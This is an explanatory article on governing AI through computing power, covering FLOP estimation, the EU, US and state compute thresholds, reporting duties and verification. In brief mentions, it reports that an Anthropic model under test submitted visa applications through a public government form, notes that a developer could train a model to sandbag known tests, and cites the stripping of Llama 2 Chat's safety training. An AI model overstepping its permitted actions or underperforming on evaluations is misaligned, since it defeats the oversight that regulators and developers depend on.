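# Monitoring AI Training Through Computing Power: Logging, Reporting, Verification and the Objections

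## What it means to monitor AI computing, and why it is proposed

Compute monitoring means tracking the computing power that companies and states use to build artificial intelligence, so that a government or an international body can find out who is training the most capable models and whether they are following the rules. Most of the methods are still proposals. The European Union has written a simple form of the idea into law, and the United States had one in force from October 2023 to January 2025. All versions depend on the fact that training a leading model leaves traces, because it takes many thousands of specialised chips working together for months.

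### Training, inference and the FLOP

Today's AI models are neural networks, which use a very long list of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. *Training* is the computation that sets the weights. Software runs a batch of examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the right ones, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this with the next batch, thousands or millions of times. *Inference* is running the finished model, for instance to answer a chatbot user's question. *Fine-tuning* is brief additional training that adapts a finished model to a particular purpose.

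The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. Dividing a run's FLOP count by a chip's speed, in operations per second, gives the time one chip would need, which shows why large runs need so many chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. It assumes that an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip with a peak speed of 990 trillion operations per second, achieves about 30% of that peak in practice. At that rate, one H100 would need about 2,100 years to train GPT-4, and ten thousand would need about eleven weeks. *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) gives 90 to 100 days for the actual run.

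Developers can lengthen a training run only so much. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, puts the economic limit at about nine months. It expects leading developers to reach that limit around 2027, after which they would have to add chips faster to keep training compute growing at the same rate, which it estimates at about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run in its data, which extend to late 2025, is for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. That run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, twenty-five times as much as GPT-4.

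The chips also need fast links to each other. Each does part of the calculation, and they must keep exchanging results as the weights change, so a slow connection leaves expensive hardware idle. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) distinguishes AI chips from consumer graphics cards by the speed of these links, because gaming cards, though they may be fast, have links too slow for the largest training runs to use them efficiently.

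Inference with one copy of a model takes fewer chips than training, perhaps only a few dozen, according to Sastry and colleagues. But so many people use these models that inference accounts for most AI computing overall (Amazon's cloud business once put inference's share at 90%). A building full of busy AI chips therefore doesn't prove that anyone is training a model there.

### The parties

The *chipmaker* designs the chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, but it has large rivals. Huawei supplies data centres in China, and Google has its own chips, called TPUs. Google's partner Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to a report in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The *data-centre operator* houses, powers and cools the machines. The *compute provider* rents them out, usually over the internet, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate that trade outside China.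 The *developer* trains the model. The *government* sets the rules and receives whatever information they require.

One company can fill several of these roles, and Google fills all but the last. This matters for monitoring because only a developer that rents its chips leaves a second set of records with another company. In a monitoring scheme, the *operator* is whoever runs the chips being monitored, and the *inspector* is whoever checks the operator's claims, whether a regulator, another state or a treaty body. Technical papers call them the "prover" and the "verifier".

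### Why governments would watch the chips

Most product regulation governs sale or use, and a government could regulate AI the same way. Sastry and colleagues expect any serious regime to include rules on use, but argue that these would not be enough for the worst risks. Anyone who downloads or steals a model's weights can run a copy on modest hardware where no regulator is monitoring it. Some harms, such as those from a newly designed pathogen, would also spread well beyond the place where the model runs. Training happens earlier, when the work is still large, slow and confined to a few organisations.

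AI developers need data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power. Sastry and colleagues single out computing power because it combines four properties that the others lack.

Computing power is *detectable*. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. The Anthropic–Amazon site at New Carlisle has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and cost about $35 billion. It was for a time the largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knew of. Sites like that need permits and grid connections, so a government can list the organisations capable of a large training run, but it can't tell from this what they are running. Sastry and colleagues also concede that a determined state might hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant.

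Computing power is *excludable*, meaning that whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it. Two customers also cannot use the same hour of the same chip. A published algorithm has neither limit, as the US government found in the 1970s when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method. Excludability gives a rule some force, since a provider can cut off a customer who breaks it.

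Computing power is *quantifiable*. A regulator can count chips and look up their speed, and the number of chips multiplied by speed and hours gives a ceiling on what an organisation could have trained. No one can do the same sum for talent. Sastry and colleagues go further and call computing power "easily measured, reported, and verified". That is true of the capacity of a set of chips, but much less so of the amount used to train one particular model, and they note in passing that measures of training compute lack full standardisation. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, makes the same complaint at more length, objecting that companies invent their own rules for measuring computing when they don't do so for financial accounts.

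The last property is a *concentrated supply chain*. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced AI chips, the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, and only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that the chips need (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). An inspector could therefore count new chips at a handful of factories before they are shipped around the world. This property is the most likely of the four to change. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that the period in which so few firms control production is already closing, and that the more ambitious checking technology could take about as long to develop and install.

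### Logging, reporting, monitoring and verification

*Logging* is keeping a record. If a developer rents 20,000 chips from a cloud company for three months, the cloud company logs the chip-hours because it bills by them. *Reporting* is sending those figures to someone else, as when the law requires either company to send them to a ministry. *Monitoring*, in the strict sense, is watching the work as it happens, for example through continuous readings of power draw and network traffic. *Verification* is checking that the record is true. Writers also use "monitoring" loosely for all of these activities, and Ansari includes billing records and customer identity checks under the term.

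A country can have logging without reporting, or reporting without verification. Large developers and cloud companies already log their computing in detail, as CSET describes, without telling any government. Ansari surveyed the rules of the EU, the US and the UK in April 2026 and found that all of them relied on figures developers supplied about themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

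*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking declared computing from searching for undeclared computing. The search is harder because the inspector has no claim to test. For example, a developer could report nine training runs accurately and leave out a tenth.

Arms control has long kept these tasks separate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), Washington and Moscow gathered most of their information under the START nuclear treaties by their own technical means, exchanged data and notifications, and then sent inspectors to confirm what the other side had declared. Anderson's *Arms Control Monitoring Regimes* (2024) treats monitoring as observing, collecting and recording information, which the parties then use to decide whether someone has broken the agreement. That decision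 is a political judgement that even good data may not settle.

### Companies at home, rivals abroad

A government is in a strong position to oversee companies on its own territory because it can require them to keep records and can fine or prosecute those that lie. Much of what it wants is early notice. Sastry and colleagues report that before the first US reporting rule, the government typically learned of a new frontier model when the public did.

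Rival states have none of those powers over each other, and their motive for checking is different. Baker and colleagues argue that a state will not restrain its own AI programme if it suspects that a competitor is secretly pressing ahead, so an agreement may depend on each side being able to check the other. Shavit adds that useful and harmful models are trained on the same hardware, so a government that cannot tell the two kinds of training apart can only use broad restrictions, such as the US ban on selling advanced chips to China. Reliable checks might allow sales for agreed purposes.

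Verifying an international agreement is technically harder than enforcing domestic rules. Shavit assumes an opponent that will cheat only if it can still appear compliant, and that has government hackers to help it. Such an opponent will also refuse to show a foreign inspector its weights, data or code. A cloud company's invoices may satisfy a domestic regulator, but a foreign state has little reason to trust them if the suspect government controls the company. Ansari finds that the mechanisms treaties would need most are the least developed, and describes the international proposals as conceptual or, at best, in early negotiation. However, arms control has never required perfect verification. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States has regarded a treaty as effectively verifiable if it could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond.

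### Where the idea came from

In March 2018, Hwang outlined the idea in the conclusion of *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper mainly about how chips shape the economics and geopolitics of AI. He observed that hardware is more centralised, easier to monitor and less able to escape control than data or software. He also warned that this advantage might not last, since new methods could reduce the need for computing power, and dependence on scarce chips would encourage people to look for them.

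US export controls restricted who could buy AI chips in October 2022, before anyone had worked out how to monitor the chips' use. In 2023, Shavit proposed that chips store occasional snapshots of the model in training, so that an inspector could establish what the chips had been used for. That October, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report the largest training runs. The next administration revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act attached extra duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The paper by Sastry and colleagues followed in February 2024. Its nineteen authors came from universities, research institutes and OpenAI, and they disagreed about which measures were desirable. By June 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* described AI verification as a research agenda of its own.

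### What monitoring cannot reach

Proponents acknowledge that monitoring computing power would miss small specialised models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of GPT-4's total or less, and Shavit gives the example of vision models for terrorist drones. Monitoring would also miss fine-tuning. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one graphics chip and $200. Once a large model exists, its weights can spread undetected and run on consumer hardware, even if the original training broke the law.

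The exclusion of small-scale work is deliberate, because monitoring it would mean policing people's personal computers, which Shavit rejects as "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Sastry and colleagues would exempt consumer hardware for similar reasons. They estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips.

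Chips that left the factory before a monitoring scheme began are an unwanted gap in its coverage. Shavit counted hundreds of thousands of them in 2023, many without the security features his design requires. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, put the worldwide total of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million.

The boundary also moves, because better algorithms reach the same ability with fewer operations each year and large sites keep growing, so runs that once looked enormous take up less of their capacity. Lee estimates that in December 2025 a single Microsoft data centre in Atlanta could complete 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month. Sastry and colleagues answer that the frontier moves too, so the most capable models of any given year will still come from the few organisations with the most chips. That is a good answer if the danger lies in the newest models. But if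 it lies in a fixed ability, such as competent help with a biological weapon, monitoring can warn of the first models to have it and will miss later ones that need less computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly find that as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks, the search for hidden facilities is the first part of enforcement to fail.

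## Setting a threshold and counting a training run's computation

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a legal duty applies. The European Union has set one at 10²⁵ FLOP, and California at 10²⁶. A developer planning a large run needs to know in advance whether it will exceed a threshold, so it needs a method for estimating the run's computation and rules for which operations to count. The same model can fall above or below a threshold depending on the method and rules used.

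### Two ways to estimate a run

The more precise method works from the design of the model. A language model reads its training data as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the forward pass that makes a prediction takes about two operations per weight (a multiplication and an addition), and the backward pass that works out the adjustments takes about four. This gives the standard approximation:

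C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the total in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, here meaning the weights, and D is the number of tokens the network reads during training, including repeats. In one worked example from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model read 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion.

The other method works from the hardware:

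C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed and U is utilisation, the share of that peak the chips achieve in practice. Utilisation is the hardest of these to determine, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, and a bill for chip-hours doesn't show how much.

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from July 2024, to try both methods. The model has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the first formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, matching Epoch AI's figure. Meta's model card reports 30.84 million hours on H100 chips. At their peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, the chips could have done 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, which implies about 35% utilisation. Meta's paper on the model reports 38% to 43%, depending on the configuration. Crashes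 and restarts could explain the difference, as could later fine-tuning if the chip-hours include it.

If Meta had published only the chip-hours, outsiders would have had to guess the utilisation. The European Commission assumes 50% in its hardware examples, which would put Llama at 5.5 × 10²⁵, about 45% too high. The 30% that Sastry and colleagues assume for GPT-4 would give 3.3 × 10²⁵. All three figures are above the EU's threshold, so the error would not matter for this model, but it would for a model closer to the threshold.

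An inspector can also check the two methods against each other, because the chip-hours can come from a cloud company's bills while the parameters and tokens come from the developer. If the implied utilisation is 5% or 90%, one of the two accounts is probably incomplete.

The EU doesn't prescribe a method. Under the guidelines, a provider (the company that puts the model on the market) must document its assumptions and give an estimate that, in its own best judgement, is accurate to within 30%. A company could therefore report 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith for a run that took 1.2 × 10²⁵. The *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI developers founded in 2023, is stricter about simplifications, accepting them only if together they change the total by less than 5%. It also suggests starting with the rough hardware method and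 using the result to decide whether a more precise count is worthwhile.

The shortcut 6 × P × D applies to dense models, in which every weight helps process every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few parts of the network, so P has to be the number of parameters active for each token. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, but according to its technical report only 37 billion are active for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, that makes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Using the full parameter count would wrongly give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times the threshold.

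### What belongs in the total

Published estimates of training compute usually cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a broad mass of data. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that the EU AI Act counts computation across all activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment. The Act names synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. The 3.8 × 10²⁵ figure for Llama is therefore a lower bound on its total under EU rules. The Commission's guidelines interpret the Act as covering all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some listed exceptions.

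**Number format.** Chips can calculate with 16-bit numbers or, about twice as fast, with less precise 8-bit ones. The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum both count every operation equally, whatever its precision, whereas the US export-control measure of a chip's power multiplies operations by their bit length. The Forum argues that the number of operations does most to determine what a model can do. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training can reach a threshold in about half the chip-hours. Anyone using the hardware formula has to know which format the run used, because H depends on it.

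**Failed runs and repeated work.** Neither the Forum nor the European Commission counts operations that chips repeat only to save memory. The Forum also leaves out abandoned versions of a model, since the final model contains nothing from them. The Commission exempts safety testing and exploratory research that yields only knowledge. These exemptions are sensible if the aim is to estimate what one model can do. But they mean that a developer's chip-hours will usually account for much more computation than it reports for its models, and an inspector comparing the two has to decide how much unreported research is plausible.

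**Synthetic data.** Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written. The European Commission counts the computation used to produce this data, even if the developer discards some of it, so if a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps the best ten, all 100 count. It doesn't count the computation behind synthetic data that anyone can download, because a developer may be unable to distinguish that data from other public text. A company could therefore lower its total by publishing its synthetic data, but its competitors would then have the data too.

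**Reinforcement learning** is a later stage of training in which the model attempts problems, software scores the attempts, and training reinforces whatever worked. Generating each token of an attempt takes a forward pass, or about 2 × P operations, which the standard formula leaves out. Learning from that token takes about 6 × P more. Under the European Commission's general rule, both parts should count because both contribute to the model's capabilities. The guidelines' treatment of synthetic data suggests that failed attempts should count too, but they exempt the training of reward models, which are separate networks that score the attempts.

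A company that fine-tunes another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the original figure is unavailable, the cutoff is a third of the relevant EU threshold, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The Commission expects few modifications to qualify at present, and the $200 fine-tuning run that removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat certainly would not.

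In **distillation**, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, called the parent. The European Commission doesn't count the computation used to train the parent toward the small model's total, although it counts both parents' training when a developer merges the weights of two models. This omission is probably the widest gap in the rules, because a company could train a parent with 10²⁶ FLOP, keep it in-house and sell only a distilled model whose own total is below 10²⁵ FLOP. If the parent's outputs were not public, the Commission would count the computation used to produce them as synthetic data generation, but that might be only a small fraction of the computation used to train the parent.

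Companies often make many variants of one underlying model, and the Forum also proposes that they report only the best of them in each six-month period. A chatbot and a separately trained safety filter would count as two models even if customers always use them together.

### The thresholds and their legal status

The EU has two thresholds. The lower one, 10²³ FLOP, helps to decide whether a model is "general-purpose" and so subject to the Act's basic documentation duties. The model must also be able to generate language, or to turn text into images or video. A chess program or a model that can only transcribe speech would not qualify, however large its training run. The Future of Life Institute's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* records that the EU's AI Office first proposed 10²². The Commission raised the figure after deciding that the models below 10²³ in its sample were unrepresentative,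 because universities and non-profits had trained them purely for research.

The Commission describes 10²³ FLOP as typical for training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. But among its own examples, a model with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, while one with 3.8 billion took only 7.5 × 10²². Under the guidelines, the number is therefore only an indication, and a model's actual abilities can override it whether the model is above or below it.

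The Act itself sets the higher threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP. The law presumes that a model trained with more computation than this has "high-impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk, so its provider must assess and reduce that risk. The provider can contest the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

American thresholds have mostly been ten times higher. Executive Order 14110 used 10²⁶, with a threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which combined 10²⁶ with a training cost of more than $100 million, but the governor vetoed it. California and New York have since enacted laws that use 10²⁶.

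| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Purpose | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 10²³ | Indicates a general-purpose model | In use since August 2025; not binding |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10²⁵ | Presumption of systemic risk | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Reports to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110, biological models | 10²³ | Reports to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
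| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ and over $100 million | Safety duties | Vetoed 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Transparency and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Transparency and incident reports | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 2027 |

### How many models are above each line

Two models had passed 10²³ FLOP by 2017. By May 2025 there were at least 324, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). In mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 publicly known models above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that it thought were probably below that threshold but could not rule out.

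That uncertainty comes from how little developers publish. Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. For many of the others, including several from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, it worked backwards from a model's scores on standard tests. When it tried this method on models whose training compute it already knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error of that size, only the developer can tell whether a model estimated at 1.5 × 10²⁵ is subject to the EU's stricter duties.

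The first model in Epoch AI's data to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 (about 10 if investment stalls, about 80 if it booms) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These figures cover only notable models and count all variants of a model as one, so a law that counted variants separately would cover more. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 models above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028.

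So a threshold that marked the frontier in 2023 will soon cover models well behind it. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, which it can do without new legislation. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to a change by April 2026, and expected tens of models to cross the threshold in the following months. The consolidated text of July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, still sets the threshold at 10²⁵.

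### Computation as a proxy for danger

Regulators count operations because they can't directly measure a model's capacity to do harm. As training compute rises, a model makes steadily and predictably fewer errors in predicting data it has not seen, but particular skills are much harder to predict. Early versions of GPT-3 could do almost no arithmetic, and performance then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps are an illusion created by all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct sum. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* replies that all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter. On either view, regulators can't determine what a model can do from its FLOP count alone.

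The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between computation and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly, and that the thresholds governments had adopted would probably fail to reduce risk.

Some dangerous models need little computation. Researchers set MegaSyn, a drug-design program, to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons agents. The biological threshold in Executive Order 14110 was meant to address specialised models, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that such a threshold may be hard to apply. An inspector may be unable to establish how much biological data went into a model, and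 the model may require less computation than any practical threshold.

General-purpose models also need less computation over time to reach the same level of ability. Research cited in the same article estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If that rate has held, an ability that took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP when GPT-4 appeared in March 2023 would take only about 6 × 10²³ now, far below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Improvements after pre-training reduce the requirement further, since fine-tuning, better prompting and tool use can each add as much capability as a five- to thirty-fold increase in training compute, at far lower cost.

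Since 2024, developers have also been putting more of their computing into later stages. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering, which moves some of the computation from training to use. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports, based on Epoch AI's estimates, that GPT-5, released in 2025, took less pre-training compute than the model before it. Had the earlier trend continued, it would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP. Capacity for running AI agents is also growing faster than computing capacity as a whole, at 4.6-fold in a year against 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026.

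Reinforcement learning is a smaller problem for thresholds than inference is. A law that counts only pre-training would miss reinforcement learning, but the EU's cumulative total includes it. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4.5, GPT-5's predecessor, took 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI could have pre-trained GPT-5 with a sixth of that and still exceeded the EU threshold before any reinforcement learning.

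None of the thresholds in the table count computation used for inference. A user can get better results from the same model by letting it work longer, or by asking the same question many times and keeping the best answer. An attacker with more chips can run more copies at once. None of this changes the model's training total, and developers rarely publish the inference data a regulator would need to adjust for it.

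### The threshold as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these points. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), argue that computation should be used only to pick out models that deserve a closer look, not to decide which safety measures a developer must take. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* takes the same position and recommends pairing the threshold with capability evaluations, in which testers try to find out what a model can do.

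A computation threshold can apply before training begins, because a developer can estimate the computation from its plans. Regulation based on evaluation results alone would have to wait until the model was trained. Evaluations are also expensive, and two competent teams may reach different conclusions about the same model. It is much harder to show that a model lacks an ability than that it has one, and a developer that wants to avoid regulation could train its model to do badly on a known test. A FLOP count is crude, but it is hard to reduce without making the model worse. A threshold near the frontier also leaves out universities and small firms, because training runs that large cost too much for them.

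False alarms are acceptable in a first filter if they can be cleared with little effort. In the EU, a provider can argue that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, and its extra duties end if the Commission agrees. This is manageable with a few dozen models above the threshold, but if there are 103 to 306, as Kumar and Manning forecast, the AI Office could spend much of its time on models that nobody considers dangerous.

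Models that the threshold misses are a more serious problem, because they never receive the evaluations that crossing it would trigger. The Commission can designate models below the threshold, but this helps only if someone has noticed them. The reply that the threshold is a first filter therefore largely fails for small specialised models, which need their own rules. Distilled models are a harder case, because they can have general abilities and low reported computation totals.

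The reply is stronger for large general-purpose models, because algorithmic progress takes time to bring the computation needed for a new ability below a threshold set well under what the largest models use. Grok 4, from July 2025, took about fifty times as much computation as the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every nine months, a model as capable as Grok 4 could be trained with less than 10²⁵ operations after a little over four years, in late 2029. With a threshold of 10²⁶, the wait would be 21 months, until spring 2027. Distillation and better fine-tuning could shorten both periods. Even so, a regulator that used the EU threshold would have years to test the first models with a new ability before others could build one unnoticed.

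France and Germany want to raise the threshold. Moving it from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ would remove many models from the AI Office's workload, but at that rate of progress it would also shorten the warning time by about two and a half years.

Some researchers would index the threshold to "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms much as economists adjust prices for inflation. This would lower the threshold in raw FLOP each year and keep it tied to a fixed level of ability, but there is no agreed way to calculate the adjustment. It would be simpler to set the threshold at a fraction of the largest run's computation, such as a tenth. Epoch AI's median projection has only 11 notable models above that level in 2030, so the number of new cases would stay small. But the threshold would keep rising while the computation needed for any given dangerous ability fell.

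## Requiring developers to report their training runs

A developer can estimate a training run's computation from its plans, so it knows before anyone else that the run will exceed a threshold. The cheapest form of monitoring is therefore to require the developer to report its estimate to a government office. Such a law must specify who reports, what triggers a report, when it is due, which office receives it, and the penalty for a false or missing report.

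A regulator that learns of a training run in advance can ask about security and testing before the weights exist. If the first report comes at release, the company may already have used the model internally for months.

### The American reporting duty, 2023 to 2025

In Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, President Biden told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing or planning to develop "dual-use foundation models". The term covers broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security or public health, for instance by helping non-experts to make biological weapons. Developers had to describe their current and planned training, who held the model weights, and how they protected the training and the weights from attack. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour. Owners of very large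 computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and total computing power.

Congress had passed no law requiring such reports, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center describes as a Cold War-era law that gives the president powers to ensure the nation's defence. The Act lets the president demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony, including for studies of whether American industry can support the military. Commerce argued in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) that defence manufacturers would need these models, so the government had to know who was building them and whether they were reliable. This use of the Act drew constitutional objections.

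Commerce began by sending a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as likely developers. Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that the companies had committed to certain categories of safety test but did not yet have to follow a common standard, which would have made their results hard to compare. Both developers and compute providers had sent in first answers by September, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*.

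That month Commerce proposed to make the survey quarterly. The rule would have applied to anyone in the United States and to American companies' foreign branches. By the 15th of January, April, July and October, they would have had to notify the department of any training run above the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations that they were carrying out or planned to carry out in the next six months. Commerce would then have sent detailed questions, and the developer would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to fix an incomplete filing and seven to clarify an answer.

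After its first filing, a company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters. This would have closed a common gap in self-reporting, because a company hiding a later run would have had to make a false statement rather than just stay silent.

Under the six-month horizon, developers would usually have had to report a training run before it began, but not always. A developer that decided on 16 April to do a run and started it in early May would not have had to report it until 15 July. Its detailed answers might not have arrived until mid-August, when a run as long as GPT-4's would already have ended.

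Possessing a large cluster was a separate trigger for reporting. The proposed cutoff was a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s working with 16-bit numbers. At 30% utilisation, such a cluster would take 39 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. A smaller cluster could reach the same total by running for longer, so the cluster trigger alone would have missed some training runs of that size.

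The proposed section had no penalty clause of its own. Under the Defense Production Act, wilful failure to comply is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. Under a separate federal statute, knowingly lying to an agency carries up to five years in prison. The fine is trivial for a company that can afford such a training run, but the threat of prison might have mattered more to the people preparing the report.

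President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had finalised the rule, and the reporting duty lapsed. The department had estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds. Grok 3, the first model known to exceed the threshold, came out in February 2025.

### Washington's measures of 2026

The federal government's more recent measures concern finished models and incidents. Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, invites developers to give federal agencies access to a new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. Agencies decide which models qualify by testing their cyber capabilities against a classified benchmark, so training compute is not a formal criterion. Developers can ask whether a model still in development will qualify, but they don't have to tell anyone that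 training has begun. The law firm Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* quotes a clause under which this part of the order can't be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance.

The White House finalised the details in August without publishing them, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington policy nonprofit, objected in Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026): "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

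The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part or agencies define the covered models narrowly. But declining may also carry risks for developers. The briefing notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and a developer might reasonably prefer an early review to such an order.

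By mid-October the White House and some leading AI companies had also released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a voluntary document that points toward self-regulation.

The administration used stronger language about incidents. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) relays an Axios report that a White House task force now requires all AI companies to disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models. The task force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but its statement named no penalty or means of enforcement. The demand came after Anthropic admitted that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department form, one in May and the rest in August.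 Anthropic told the department about them in October, and none were processed. Even if every company complied, the government would learn only that something had gone wrong with a model, perhaps months after its training ended.

### Notification in the European Union

The EU AI Act contains the clearest example of a reporting duty that can apply during training. Article 52 requires a provider to notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, once its model meets the threshold for systemic risk or the provider knows that it will. According to the Act's preamble, developers can know this before training ends because they allocate computing power in advance. For example, a company that approves a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, five times the threshold, knows on the day of approval that the model will meet the threshold.

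The deadline is less clear for a model near the threshold. Reinforcement learning counts toward the total, but a developer might plan a pre-training run of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and decide only later how much reinforcement learning to add. It could then truthfully say that it did not know the total until late in the process. The permitted 30% error in its estimate gives it further leeway.

The notification must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold, and the provider can use it to contest the presumption of systemic risk. If the Commission discovers a model that nobody has reported, it can designate the model as having systemic risk.

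The duty falls on companies that put models on the EU market. A developer that trains a very large model only for in-house use, such as research or training smaller models, can therefore reasonably argue that it does not have to notify the Commission. The Act also gives companies until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents, fine a company for supplying misleading ones, and evaluate the model itself. These powers let the Commission question a notification it doubts, but it first needs a reason to doubt it.

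### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model above the law's threshold. Starting a training run can therefore bring a company under the law, but the company doesn't have to tell the state that it has started.

Most of the duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report on its intended uses and their risk assessments. The law doesn't require this report to state the model's training compute.

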